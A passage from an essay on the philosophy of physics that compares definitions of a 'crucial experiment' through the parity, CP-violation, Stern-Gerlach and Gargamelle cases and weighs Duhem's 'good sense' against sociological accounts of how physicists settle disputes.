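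The search still assumed that the particle appears as a narrow bump and decays into exactly two jets of an unusual kind. To cover particles too heavy for the LHC to produce, physicists use a different method, called effective field theory. They add terms to the Standard Model's equations that stand for the indirect effects of unknown heavy particles. For many processes, the change is roughly

rate = Standard Model rate × (1 + c × E²/Λ²)

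where E is the energy of the collision between partons, Λ is the energy scale at which the new particles would appear, and c is the strength of their effect. If c is 1 and Λ is 10,000 GeV, the rate changes by 1 per cent at 1,000 GeV and by 9 per cent at 3,000 GeV. A measurement that agrees with the Standard Model to within 1 per cent at 1,000 GeV therefore limits every theory with effects of this form, whether or not anyone has proposed it.

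The limits depend on which terms physicists include. Mättig and Stöltzner note that the full series is infinite and that physicists use only a few terms in practice. The simplest set of leading terms contains 59, but the number rises to about 2,500 when each type of quark and lepton can behave differently. If the effects of two terms cancel in a measurement, physicists who vary one term at a time will set limits that are too strict.

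Effective field theory also does not apply to unknown particles light enough to be produced directly. Some of these would escape general searches too, if they interacted too weakly or decayed into low-momentum particles that the trigger discards. If a general search did find an excess, physicists would still face Duhem's first problem.

Neither method can find a theory that gives the same predictions as the Standard Model for everything experimenters can currently measure. Such a theory might still describe a very different world, just as Einstein's theory of gravity describes a very different world from Newton's while giving almost the same predictions for most planets.

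## Criteria for calling an experiment crucial

Weber and Baetu agree on most of what Meselson and Stahl found but disagree on whether the experiment was crucial, partly because they use the word differently. Philosophers and physicists have defined "crucial" in at least five ways. The same experiment can count as crucial under one definition but not another, and each definition has a weakness that shows in at least one case.

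### Five definitions

In the traditional sense, a crucial experiment shows by itself, and for good, which of two rival hypotheses is true. Francis Bacon introduced the idea in 1620 as the *instantia crucis*, named after the signposts at crossroads. Robert Hooke wrote of an *experimentum crucis* in 1665, and Isaac Newton used the phrase in 1672 for a two-prism experiment intended to prove that sunlight consists of rays that glass bends by different amounts. Cassini (2015), in *Una reivindicación de los experimentos cruciales*, doubts that Newton's experiment qualifies, because Newton did not say which rival hypotheses it tested.

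Imre Lakatos held that no experiment is crucial when scientists perform it, "except perhaps psychologically". As Mättig and Stöltzner explain his reasoning, an experiment belongs to a research programme, and scientists can judge it only by how the whole programme fares against its competitors, which takes time.

Allan Franklin and the philosopher Slobodan Perovic call an experiment crucial if it decides unequivocally between two theories or two classes of theory. An experiment is only "persuasive" if it convinces most physicists but alternative explanations still need testing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Discovery of CP Violation*, they attribute the difference to the length and complexity of the derivation from hypothesis to result, or to the number of auxiliary hypotheses it needs.

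Mättig and Stöltzner require a statistically and systematically significant result that meets condition (a) and at least one of the other two:

- (a) It is seminal or decisive for the further development of its field.
- (b) It adds a new concept to physics.
- (c) It leads physicists to reject one or more solutions to a significant problem, or refutes an established concept.

The last definition comes from *Crucial Experiments* (2026), an article in *Philosophy Compass*. A crucial experiment tests two or more rival hypotheses and, if successful, confirms only one and refutes the others. It need not refute every possible rival or be decisive. Cassini probably wrote the article, since its abstract begins in nearly the same words as the abstract of Cassini's *Reinterpreting Crucial Experiments* (2023), which argues that Duhem's followers confused crucial experiments with decisive ones.

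Cassini's 2015 paper states the structure more exactly. Experimenters look for conditions C under which two rival theories imply incompatible events, e₁ and e₂. They then produce C and observe the result. The experiment succeeds if it confirms one theory and counts against the rest, and fails if it confirms all of them or counts against all of them. A success is decisive only if it also gives sufficient reason to accept or reject one of the theories. Cassini argues that Foucault and Hippolyte Fizeau, who made the same comparison of light in air and water in 1850, already understood the limits that Duhem later described but still considered their results crucial.

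### Parity violation

Physicists used to assume that the mirror image of any physical process obeys the same laws as the process itself, which they called parity conservation. In the early 1950s this assumption led to a puzzle about two particles, the tau and the theta, which had the same mass and lifetime. The theta decayed into two pions and the tau into three, and a single particle could not do both if its decays conserved parity. Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, examined whether the weak force, which causes these decays, conserves parity. If it does not, the tau and theta can be one particle. They found good evidence of parity conservation for the strong and electromagnetic forces but none for the weak force, because nobody had tested it.

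One proposed test of mirror symmetry used spinning radioactive nuclei. Suppose a nucleus spins anticlockwise, seen from above, and sends out an electron downwards. In a mirror beside it, the nucleus spins clockwise and the electron still goes down. Turning this mirror image upside down gives a nucleus that spins anticlockwise and sends its electron up. If the mirror image is as likely as the original, a collection of nuclei that all spin anticlockwise must send equal numbers of electrons up and down.

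Chien-Shiung Wu, an expert on radioactive decay at Columbia University, carried out this test with a low-temperature group at the US National Bureau of Standards. *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (Wu, Ambler and colleagues, 1957) describes the method.

1. They grew a layer containing radioactive cobalt, about 0.05 millimetres thick, on top of a crystal of cerium magnesium nitrate. The layer had to be thin so that electrons could escape.
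2. They cooled the crystal to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. At that temperature heat no longer jumbles the spins, and a modest magnetic field can line up most of the nuclei.
3. A small detector two centimetres above the cobalt gave off a flash for each electron that hit it. A clear plastic rod, over a metre long, carried the light out of the cold vessel.
4. Two further counters recorded gamma rays, which aligned cobalt nuclei emit unevenly. The unevenness showed how well the nuclei were aligned.
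5. They counted electrons for several minutes while the crystal warmed up, then repeated the run with the field reversed.

Wu (2008), in *The Discovery of the Parity Violation in Weak Interactions*, recalls that the nuclei in the thin layer at first stayed aligned for only a few seconds. The group built a cold housing around the layer from more crystals, but the glue failed at low temperature and the housing collapsed, so they tied the pieces together with nylon thread. In mid-December 1956 they saw a real difference between the two directions along the spin axis. Of every 200 electrons that left along that axis, about 125 went opposite to the spin and 75 went in the same direction as the spin.

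If θ is the angle between a nucleus's spin and its electron's path, the number of electrons at that angle is proportional to

1 + A × P × (v/c) × cos θ

where P is the degree of alignment, v/c is the electron's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and A measures how strongly the decay violates parity. A is zero if the decay conserves parity and cannot be larger than 1 in either direction. The observed asymmetry was −0.25, P was 0.65 and v/c was 0.6. The crystal also scattered about a third of the electrons back, which hid part of the effect, so Wu multiplied by 3/2:

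A ≈ −0.25 × 1.5 / (0.65 × 0.6) ≈ −1

The violation was therefore about as large as it could be. A later Columbia experiment measured A as −1.01 ± 0.02.

The magnetism in the apparatus could also have bent the electrons' paths, so the group spent the next weeks checking their assumptions.

| Assumption | Check |
|---|---|
| The asymmetry came from the aligned nuclei | It vanished at the same time as the unevenness in the gamma rays |
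| The field did not disturb the electron counter | With the crystal warm, the counting rate did not depend on the direction of the field |
| Magnetism left over from the cooling had no effect | Reversing the field used for cooling did not reverse the asymmetry |
| The housing did not distort the field | Cobalt on a plastic disc in the same housing, too warm to align, gave no asymmetry |
| Magnetism inside the crystal did not deflect electrons | Cobalt solution rubbed into the crystal's surface and dried gave no asymmetry |

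Wu's team finished on 9 January 1957. By then Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich, who had heard of Wu's early results, had found the same violation in a different process. They stopped muons in a block of carbon and found that the decay electrons came out more often in one direction. Jerome Friedman and Valentine Telegdi found a four-sigma asymmetry in the same decays with another technique. Neither experiment used cobalt or a cold crystal, so a magnetic fault in Wu's apparatus could not have caused their results.

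Many physicists had expected parity to be conserved. In *The Violation of Parity Conservation*, Franklin (2005) reports that Wolfgang Pauli was ready to bet a very large sum on it and that Felix Bloch offered to bet his hat. Both abandoned that view as soon as they saw the results. Franklin calls this perhaps the clearest crucial experiment in the history of physics.

Around 1930 Richard Cox and his student Carl Chase scattered electrons from radium twice off metal targets and found more going to one side than the other, which was evidence of parity violation. They were looking for a wave property of electrons, and nobody connected the result with parity. Lee and Yang missed it in their survey. Physicists recognized what the result meant only after 1957, when they repeated such experiments and obtained similar results.

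### CP violation

Wu's experiment also implied that the weak force treats particles and antiparticles differently. Physicists hoped that the two violations would cancel, so that the laws would stay the same if one mirrored a process and also replaced every particle with its antiparticle. This combined symmetry is called CP. Neutral kaons allowed a test. One kind decays quickly, usually into two pions, and the other lives several hundred times as long. If CP holds, the long-lived kind cannot decay into two pions.

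In June 1963 James Cronin, Val Fitch, James Christenson and René Turlay studied long-lived kaons at the Brookhaven laboratory. Cronin (2008) recalls in *The Experimental Discovery of CP Violation* that their main aim was to check a strange result about kaons passing through hydrogen. In their proposal they promised only a stricter upper limit on the rate of two-pion decays, and they did not expect to see any.

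The kaons travelled about 300 times the average decay distance of the short-lived kind before they reached the detector, so only about one short-lived kaon in 10¹³⁰ should have been left. The physicists measured the momenta of the two charged particles from each decay. From these they calculated the parent's mass, assuming both particles were pions, and the angle between the pair's total momentum and the beam. For a two-pion decay, the mass should be that of the kaon, 498 MeV, and the angle should be zero. They found 45 ± 9 such decays among 22,700, or about two in a thousand. Earlier experiments had shown only that the rate was below about three in a thousand.

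Long-lived kaons can turn into short-lived ones when they pass through matter, and the beam crossed a bag of helium. But the physicists had measured this effect in other materials, and in helium it was far too weak to explain the unexpected pion pairs. They also put a tungsten block at five places in the beam to produce short-lived kaons. The pion pairs from these kaons looked the same in the detector as the unexpected ones, so the apparatus evidently identified two-pion decays correctly.

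Even if the decays were genuine, several assumptions separated them from the conclusion that CP fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article lists six:

- Quantum states combine according to the principle of superposition.
- Particles decay exponentially even after 300 lifetimes.
- Both decay products were ordinary pions, and pions are bosons, the class of particles that can share a quantum state.
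- The decay produced no other particle.
- The beam contained no other particle similar to the kaon.
- Nothing in the surroundings produced short-lived kaons.

Theorists proposed at least ten ways to save CP, mostly by denying one of these. Some suggested that the excess of matter over antimatter in our part of the universe creates a field that causes the decays. The decay rate should then depend on the kaon's energy, but experiments in Britain and at CERN found no such dependence in early 1965 (CERN Courier, *CP violation's early days*, 2014). Others suggested an unseen extra particle or an unusual type of pion. Fitch tested the decays further in 1965 by mixing them with two-pion decays of short-lived kaons made in matter (Blucher, *Discovery of CP Violation*, 2024). The two sets interfered like waves, which is possible only if both end in exactly the same particles.

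Kazuhiko Nishijima and M. H. Saffouri proposed that the pions came from kaons in a "shadow" universe that interacts with ours only through the weak force. Everett pointed out that charged kaons should then decay equally often into an ordinary neutral pion and a shadow one. Experiments that detected the neutral pion would therefore measure a lower decay rate than experiments that did not need to detect it. Both kinds of experiment measured the same rate.

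Physicists had tested and rejected all ten proposals by the end of 1967, but most of them had accepted CP violation two years earlier. The theorist Prentki wrote in 1965 that the price of saving CP in some of these ways was "extremely high". Franklin and Perovic therefore classify the experiment as persuasive and describe its acceptance as a pragmatic solution to the Duhem-Quine problem.

The experiment did not determine the cause of the CP violation. In 1964 Lincoln Wolfenstein attributed it to a new, extremely weak force, and this theory remained viable for 35 years. Then experiments at CERN and Fermilab found a type of CP violation that such a force could not produce. Their results support the Standard Model's explanation, which requires at least three families of quarks.

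### The Stern-Gerlach experiment

An electron circling a nucleus makes the atom a tiny magnet. A magnetic field that is stronger on one side than the other pushes such an atom sideways, with a force that depends on the direction the atom points. In classical physics the atoms in a beam can point in any direction, so the beam should widen into a single spot that is densest in the middle. In the quantum theory of Niels Bohr and Arnold Sommerfeld, the atom's magnetism along the field can have only two values, ±eh/4πm, where e and m are the electron's charge and mass and h is Planck's constant. The beam should therefore split in two.

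Otto Stern proposed an experiment in 1921 to get a "clear-cut decision" between the classical and quantum views. Europhysics News (2019) reports that Stern thought the quantum idea completely contradicted common sense. Stern and Walther Gerlach sent silver atoms through a non-uniform magnetic field and at first saw only a widened spot. After they replaced a round opening with a narrow slit, which let more atoms through, the beam split clearly in two. Physicists saw this as a victory for Bohr and Sommerfeld.

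The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Right Experiment, Wrong Theory* explains that Stern and Gerlach had applied the theory wrongly. They assumed that the electron's orbit gave a silver atom one unit of angular momentum, but it gives none. Neither the classical theory nor Bohr and Sommerfeld's predicts a split for such an atom. The quantum mechanics that replaced Bohr and Sommerfeld's theory did not explain the split at first either. It implies that a beam of atoms with L units of orbital angular momentum splits into 2L + 1 parts, so one for silver and three for atoms with L = 1.

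In 1925 George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit proposed that the electron has a spin of half a unit. They wanted to explain features of atomic spectra and did not mention Stern and Gerlach. With spin ½ in place of L, the formula gives two parts. Because the electron's g-factor is about 2, spin also gives the magnetic moment of ±eh/4πm that Stern had expected from the orbit, so the agreement in 1922 was a coincidence.

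Gerlach and Stern stated in 1924, "apart from any theory", that silver atoms in a magnetic field have only two values of magnetism along the field, equal in size and opposite in direction. That statement is still correct, although the theory physicists took it to support is not. Cassini argues that the result of a crucial experiment can always be described in terms neutral between the rival theories, which is why it can outlast them.

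### The verdicts compared

The table applies each definition to the three cases. Franklin and Perovic, and Mättig and Stöltzner, stated their own verdicts. The other verdicts follow from the definitions.

| Definition | Parity, 1957 | CP, 1964 | Stern-Gerlach, 1922 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacon and Newton | Crucial, if one grants the assumptions about the apparatus | Not crucial, because later tests had to exclude the alternatives | Not crucial, because both rival theories were false |
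| Lakatos | Only in hindsight | Only in hindsight | Only in hindsight, and for a different theory |
| Franklin and Perovic | Crucial | Persuasive | Crucial for classical against quantum physics, but not for Bohr and Sommerfeld's theory |
| Mättig and Stöltzner | Crucial: (a) and (c) | Crucial: (a) and (c) | Crucial throughout, though which of (b) and (c) it met changed |
| *Crucial Experiments* | Crucial, and soon decisive | Crucial, but not decisive at first | Apparently successful in 1922, later a failure for both original rivals |

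The parity experiment was crucial in 1957 by every definition except Lakatos's. One reason is that a decay either conserves parity or does not, so refuting one hypothesis establishes the other, and Duhem's argument about unproposed theories does not apply. The same is true of CP conservation. Bohr and Sommerfeld's theory and the classical theory, however, could both be false, and both turned out to be false.

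### Weak points of the definitions

The traditional definition is too strict, because every experiment depends on auxiliary assumptions. Even in the test of parity, where the rival hypotheses were contradictory, the verdict depended on the five assumptions in the table of checks.

Lakatos's view makes the verdict depend on later history. The Stern-Gerlach experiment supports him, since physicists in 1922 were wrong about what it showed. But by late January 1957 three experiments had found parity violation in two different processes, and nothing that happened later changed the verdict. Physicists also have to decide what to work on next, and a label they can apply only decades later does not help them. If hindsight is enough, there is as much reason to call Cox and Chase's experiment crucial as Wu's, although theirs changed nobody's mind.

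Mättig and Stöltzner object that Franklin and Perovic's definition depends on how many rival explanations happen to exist. They say Wu's experiment might have stopped being crucial if someone had proposed a new way to save parity a few months later. The objection is only partly fair, because Franklin and Perovic base the distinction on the derivation and its assumptions. Theorists could propose ten ways to save CP because the derivation rested on at least six assumptions they could deny.

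Counting assumptions also has a problem. Franklin and Perovic write that one could see the violation of parity "by inspection", but this leaves out the assumptions about Wu's apparatus. If we count those, a collider experiment with thousands of assumptions could never be crucial, however well physicists had tested the assumptions. It makes more sense to count only the assumptions that a defender of the losing theory could still plausibly reject. For parity, hardly any were left by the end of January 1957. For CP, there were several in 1964 and none by the end of 1967, so the later experiments completed the test the Princeton group had begun.

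Mättig and Stöltzner's definition rests partly on an experiment's importance instead of its evidence. The discovery of parity violation clearly meets condition (a). According to NIST's *Reversal of the Parity Conservation Law*, it resolved the tau-theta puzzle and helped physicists towards a more unified theory of the forces. But suppose Wu's group had found equal numbers of electrons in both directions, with the same precision. Wu expected that such a result would at least end speculation about a large violation in these decays. It would have decided between the same two hypotheses equally well, but it would have confirmed what nearly everyone believed and probably changed the field very little. Whether the experiment was crucial would then depend on its result. Condition (a) also depends on what physicists do afterwards, which is close to the fault Mättig and Stöltzner find in Franklin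 and Perovic. They acknowledge that their proposal needs testing on more examples.

The definition in *Crucial Experiments* avoids this because it concerns the comparison and not its consequences. But it would count a test against a rival that nobody takes seriously, and "confirms" can mean anything from a slight preference to overwhelming evidence. It also makes the verdict depend on which rivals exist. Cox and Chase's result did not count against parity conservation in 1930 because nobody had yet questioned the principle. That seems acceptable, because an experiment cannot decide between theories that nobody is comparing. This definition is the most useful of the five, as long as anyone who calls an experiment crucial also says how strong its verdict was.

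### A checklist

Someone who wants to judge a claim that a test was crucial can work through these questions.

1. Which hypotheses did the test compare? If they are contradictories, as with parity, refuting one establishes the other. If both could be false, as with the two theories of the atom in 1922, it does not.
2. Did the rivals predict results that differ by much more than the uncertainty? In 2012 this was true of the Standard Model with and without a Higgs boson, but not of the Standard Model and rivals with a very similar particle.
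3. Which assumptions could a defender of the losing hypothesis still reject, and has anyone tested them separately?
4. Has another experiment reached the same verdict with different assumptions, as the muon experiments did for parity?
5. What does the result say when stated without either theory? Whatever is left should survive if both theories turn out to be wrong.
6. Would the opposite result have been just as informative? If not, the claim may be about the importance of the discovery and not about the strength of the test.

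## Whether evidence or judgement makes an experiment crucial

To use the checklist, someone has to decide which assumptions a defender of the losing hypothesis could still plausibly reject. Philosophers disagree about whether the evidence or people's judgement settles this. Duhem's argument starts from the point that logic allows a physicist whose prediction fails either to change an assumption or to replace the theory.

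1. Physicists nevertheless come to agree on one choice.
2. Something other than logic must bring about this agreement.
3. That something is good sense, and it makes the agreement reasonable.

Few people in the dispute reject the first two steps, and the disagreement is about the third. *Experiment in Physics* notes that even the critics of experimental evidence accept that physicists reach a consensus. The second step does not rule out a role for evidence, because evidence can strongly support a hypothesis without proving it, as Weber argued about the copying of DNA.

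### Good sense as a quality of the scientist

Duhem took the idea of good sense from Blaise Pascal, who distinguished a mathematical mind, which reasons rigorously from principles, from an intuitive mind, which grasps many details at once and to which good sense belongs. *Duhemian good sense and agent reliabilism* (2017) gives one of Duhem's examples, in which Louis Pasteur expected an injection to kill rabbits. If one injected rabbit lived or one untreated rabbit died, Pasteur did not have to give up his hypothesis, because some accident might have interfered. Scientists use good sense to decide when such failures count against a hypothesis, much as a court weighs the evidence on both sides before reaching a verdict.

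Duhem thought that physicists improve their good sense by studying history. In a comparison described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody can tell from a single glance where a ball in flight will land, but someone who has followed it from the start can make a good guess. Duhem believed that someone who knows how physics has developed can similarly judge where it is heading.

Stump (2011), in *The Scientist as Impartial Judge*, stresses that Duhem also set moral conditions. Besides being skilled in mathematics and experiment, a physicist must be "an impartial and faithful judge", free of vanity and envy. Stump therefore compares Duhem with virtue epistemologists, who hold that a belief is justified by the intellectual character of the person who forms it. On this reading, an experiment would be crucial if physicists of good character and judgement took it to settle the question.

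Duhem's writings support different answers. Stump quotes a later essay in which Duhem says that physicists choose between logically equivalent theories for reasons of elegance, simplicity and convenience, which vary from person to person. Only a new fact that fits one theory and not the other could force the choice. Stump gives more weight to the passages on good sense, in which Duhem expects every controversy to end, and answers the objection that good sense is vague by saying that a decision can be rational without following a rule. That is true, but people then need some other way to tell good decisions from bad ones.

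Ivanova (2010), in *Pierre Duhem's Good Sense as a guide to Theory Choice*, finds substantial differences between Duhem and the virtue epistemologists. According to *Duhemian good sense and agent reliabilism*, Ivanova's main objection is that Duhem used good sense to explain afterwards why physicists had chosen well, not to justify the choice, and that a theory's success in predicting something new is what justifies confidence in it. The paper replies that Ivanova conflates good sense with the claim that physicists have it. The claim explains their choices, but good sense itself can justify them if it is a stable and reliable ability.

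The reply works only if good sense is reliable, and physicists can find that out only by comparing past choices with later evidence. They therefore need evidence to decide whose judgement to trust. Ivanova and Paternotte (2012), in *Theory choice, good sense and social consensus*, propose instead that good sense promotes agreement among scientists. This fits the first step of Duhem's argument well, but a community can agree on something false.

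Duhem's own career is a problem for the theory. Gillies points out that Duhem rejected atoms, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and Einstein's relativity, and so chose the wrong side in almost every scientific controversy. Yet he knew the history of physics better than nearly anyone alive. This knowledge may even have misled him. He preferred Helmholtz's theory of electromagnetism to Maxwell's partly because it continued an older tradition, and someone who expects physics to develop gradually will distrust an abrupt change. Henri Poincaré, by contrast, wrote in 1902 that physicists would never give up the principles of Newton's mechanics, but by 1904 he was working on a replacement for them.

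Gillies agrees with Duhem that physicists need good sense, but concludes that this is a starting point for further work rather than a solution. Nobody has explained what produces good sense or why some very intelligent people lack it. I find no answer in Stump's reading, which shifts the question from the choice to the person who makes it.

### How the Gargamelle physicists were persuaded

Some sociologists explain the end of disputes differently. Harry Collins thought that physicists escape the experimenters' regress by negotiation. Andrew Pickering, who wrote a history of 1970s particle physics, argued that physicists accept results that suit their work. His best-known example is the discovery of weak neutral currents, interactions in which a neutrino can strike a particle and remain a neutrino.

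The discovery came in 1973 from Gargamelle, a bubble chamber at CERN. A bubble chamber is a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles that cameras photograph. A neutral-current event in Gargamelle looked like a spray of particles with no muon. But a neutron can produce the same picture. Neutrinos knock neutrons out of the material around the chamber, and neutrons leave no trail, so when one enters the chamber and hits a nucleus, the photograph shows only the resulting spray.

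The physicists could separate neutrino events from neutron events by position. Neutrinos cross the whole chamber almost undisturbed, so their events should be spread evenly, whereas neutrons soon hit something and should cause events mostly near the edges. If neutrons came in only at the front and travelled 0.7 metres on average before hitting a nucleus, the front half of a region four metres long would contain about 17 times as many neutron events as the back half. In practice, the physicists also had to allow for neutrons knocking out further neutrons that travel deeper.

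They also had a single photograph of an electron that a neutrino had knocked forward. Neutrons are very unlikely to produce a lone electron. Almost all the neutrinos in the beam were muon neutrinos, which can knock an electron forward without producing a muon only through a neutral current.

*Experiment in Physics* reports Galison's finding that members of the group trusted different evidence. Several gave the most weight to the photograph of the electron, while others found it decisive that the candidates and the neutron background were distributed differently in space. Galison explains this largely by two traditions in particle physics. Physicists who use detectors that make pictures look for a "golden event", one picture so clear that it needs no further data, while those who use electronic counters rely on statistics.

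Kent Staley replies that both traditions use the same statistical reasoning, even when a claim depends on one event. A golden event is convincing only if imitations are very rare. Suppose the physicists had expected 0.03 imitations of the electron event in all their photographs. The chance of at least one would be about 3 per cent, a significance of less than two sigma. The photograph would have been a strong reason to keep looking, but on its own it would not have met a modern standard for a discovery. Staley's view also fits Gargamelle better, since some members of that group found a statistical argument decisive even though they worked with pictures.

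Members of the group could disagree about which evidence was best and still have good reason to agree about neutral currents, because the two arguments relied on different assumptions. The argument from the electron event relied on the beam containing few electron neutrinos, while the argument from positions relied on an assumption about how far neutrons travel. An error in one of these assumptions would not have undermined the other argument.

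### Pickering's explanation and Franklin's reply

Pickering wrote that physicists accepted the neutral current "because they could see how to ply their trade more profitably" if it was real. He also argued that scientific communities tend to reject data that conflict with their commitments and to adjust their techniques to find phenomena that agree with those commitments.

The American experiment E1A supports part of this, because its trigger excluded neutral currents until theory had made them interesting. But if neutral currents had not existed, the new trigger would have recorded only background.

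Franklin replies that physicists had good reasons, and that Pickering's two motives can conflict. Overthrowing an accepted theory often creates more work than confirming it, as the discoveries of parity and CP violation did. A community protecting its existing commitments would have resisted both discoveries, while one seeking new work would have welcomed them. If one motive or the other can explain any outcome, the explanation is too flexible to test. Neutral currents also contradicted the textbooks of the 1960s.

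Bogen and Woodward argued in 1988 that physicists identified neutral currents in the data by statistical analysis, and only then asked what the currents meant for the theory. Schindler answered in 2011 that the theory under test had helped physicists decide which data to trust. If Schindler is right, some of the support for the theory was circular, but this would matter less if the result changed little under other assumptions about the background.

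A later dispute shows more exactly where Pickering and Franklin differ. The electroweak theory implies that neutral currents act differently on electrons depending on whether their spins point along or against their direction of travel. In the late 1970s, experiments on atoms at the University of Washington and at Oxford did not find this effect. Similar experiments at Berkeley and Novosibirsk found it, as did the E122 experiment at SLAC in California, which scattered electrons with aligned spins off deuterium.

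Pickering and Franklin agree that physicists accepted the theory because of E122. Pickering asks why no theorist looked for a variant that would fit both E122 and the negative atomic results. The E122 physicists had tested one class of variants, hybrid models, and found a fit probability of only 0.0006. But Pickering points out that recipes for building others had been available since 1972. Franklin accepts that a theorist could have built one, but asks why anyone would have wanted to, given that the atomic results were uncertain and contradicted one another.

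Franklin has the better argument. The possibility of a variant shows only that logic alone did not determine the choice, not that physicists chose out of self-interest. Physicists do propose alternatives when they see a reason to, as they did at least ten times after the discovery of CP violation.

Pickering's account is weakest when two groups contradict each other. Morpurgo found no free quarks, while Fairbank reported finding them. Pickering wrote that such differences are "continually bubbling up in practice, without any special causes behind them". But Fairbank's values changed when his group analysed the data blind, which suggests that the disagreement had a cause physicists could look for.

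Franklin's reply does not answer one part of Pickering's view. Physicists may have good reasons to accept a result and also find it useful, and the published arguments do not show which of the two persuaded them. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whose work Mättig and Stöltzner discuss, distinguishes reasons to pursue a theory, such as simplicity and the promise of further work, from reasons to think it reliable, such as support from a wide range of evidence. Pickering's evidence about what physicists found useful bears mainly on what they chose to pursue.

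Physicists relied on both evidence and judgement in accepting the Higgs boson. According to Mättig and Stöltzner, they reached agreement before they had excluded every alternative, based partly on a pragmatic view of which research looked promising. After 2012, physicists assumed a Standard Model Higgs boson as the best approximation in most analyses, while others searched for departures from it. Working from this assumption did not commit anyone to its being exactly true.

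### Whether method has replaced good sense

Mättig and Stöltzner think Duhem's idea of good sense may have been useful in his day but is too vague for large experiments. At best, they say, it is an umbrella term for the strategies Franklin has collected. They rely instead on assumptions that physicists have tested under many conditions and on stated conventions such as five sigma. Ritson and Staley add that Duhem could only point to past choices that later evidence had supported, whereas physicists who evaluate uncertainties can separate strong assumptions from weak ones at the time.

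In blind analysis, for example, a method replaces a demand on the experimenter's character. Duhem wrote that an experimenter must keep the consequences of the theory in a watertight compartment, apart from the work of establishing the facts, and that this takes a rare detachment from one's own ideas. Physicists who cannot see the result do not need that detachment, at least while choosing the cuts, so vain or envious people can carry out a blind analysis as well as anyone, provided they follow the rules.

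Defenders of good sense can fairly reply that someone had to choose the rules. Calling good sense an umbrella term for Franklin's strategies doesn't explain how physicists decide which ones a particular experiment needs. Ritson and Staley answer that physicists could never report a measurement if they had to wait for a procedure that finds every possible error. That is a good reason to go on without such a procedure, but not a reason to think they do so without judgement.

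### The judgements that remain

The table lists decisions that physicists still have to make in a large experiment and, for each, a case in which they later corrected or tested a decision of that kind.

| Decision | Where physicists record it | A later correction or test |
|---|---|---|
| Which events to keep | The trigger settings | E1A changed its trigger to accept events without a muon |
| Which errors to include, and how large | The list of systematic uncertainties | LHCb found that misidentified particles were not negligible |
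| When the checks are sufficient | The checks described in the paper | OPERA found the loose fibre months after its announcement |
| How large a surplus counts as a discovery | A threshold, ideally set in advance | Physicists raised the three-sigma standard when they realized how many plots they made |
| When to stop looking for errors | The point at which they unblind the analysis | Repeated measurements showed that Einstein and de Haas had stopped too early |
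| Which rival explanations to take seriously | The discussion in the paper, often only in part | Theorists proposed ten ways to save CP, and experimenters tested them all |

Most of these decisions involve a claim about the world. When LHCb's physicists treated the misidentified particles as negligible, they implied that stricter electron requirements would not change R_K, and other physicists could check that. Physicists make such judgements provisionally, before they have all the evidence, so judgement and evidence do not compete. Writing the judgements down lets others find out whether they were right.

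The threshold for a discovery is different, because it also depends on how bad it would be to announce a particle that does not exist or to miss one that does. More data can show how often three-sigma surpluses disappear, but not how many false announcements physicists should tolerate. Ritson and Staley leave this choice of how much risk to accept to good sense. Physicists can state the choice and argue about it, and a reader who prefers a stricter threshold can apply it to the published result. People with different thresholds may disagree about whether a four-sigma result was crucial while agreeing about everything the experiment measured.

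Writing a judgement down is a limited safeguard. Experimenters cannot record an assumption they do not know they are making, and critics may share their expectations, as the measurements that drifted towards accepted values suggest. Later data may also never arrive. The Tevatron has closed, so nobody can repeat CDF's measurement of the W mass with the same beams. Physicists then still have to choose which result to use, and for the time being that choice depends more on judgement than on evidence.

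### What would count for each view

The philosopher Ian Hacking suspected that the argument could not be settled. In *The Social Construction of What?* he noted that people who think reasons decide disputes can always find reasons afterwards, while those who think interests decide them can always find a point at which the reasons were not conclusive. This fairly describes arguments over finished cases, but the two views make different predictions about disputes that are still open.

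If good sense is a reliable quality of individuals, the same physicists should repeatedly judge disputed results correctly in advance. A researcher could test this by asking named physicists for their verdicts on open disputes and comparing them with the outcomes. The test would need many disputes, because if 100 people guess at random on five disputes with two possible outcomes, about three of them will get all five right. Mättig and Stöltzner's surveys cannot serve this purpose, since the replies were anonymous. If nobody did better than chance over many disputes, that would support Ivanova's reading, because people would then be recognizing good sense only afterwards.

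Pickering's view would gain support if physicists regularly accepted convenient results that had passed fewer checks than the inconvenient ones they rejected. Someone would have to say beforehand which result was convenient, because otherwise any outcome could be explained afterwards. Physicists' expectations for the LHC meet this condition. If the Standard Model remains valid up to the energies at which gravity becomes important, quantum corrections to the mass of the Higgs boson have to cancel to many decimal places. Many physicists thought this unnatural and expected the LHC to produce new particles that would make such a cancellation unnecessary. Mättig and Stöltzner call naturalness arguably the most influential guide for new theories in the preceding two decades. New particles would have vindicated that principle and given thousands of people work, yet physicists at the LHC had reported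 none by 2018. The excess near 750 GeV would have been just as welcome, and physicists gave it up when more data did not confirm it. Both cases count against Pickering, though physicists could still accept convenient results too readily in smaller experiments that few people check.

The claim that method has replaced good sense implies that stated uncertainties are about right. When much more precise measurements become available, about 68 per cent of independent earlier results should lie within one sigma of the new values and about 95 per cent within two. If 15 out of 100 missed by more than two sigma, physicists would be leaving out errors too often, and the judgement of what to include would matter more than Ritson and Staley suggest. Another test would be to give the same data to separate teams who cannot see one another's choices. If their answers differed by more than their quoted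 uncertainties, the choice of team would be an unlisted assumption.
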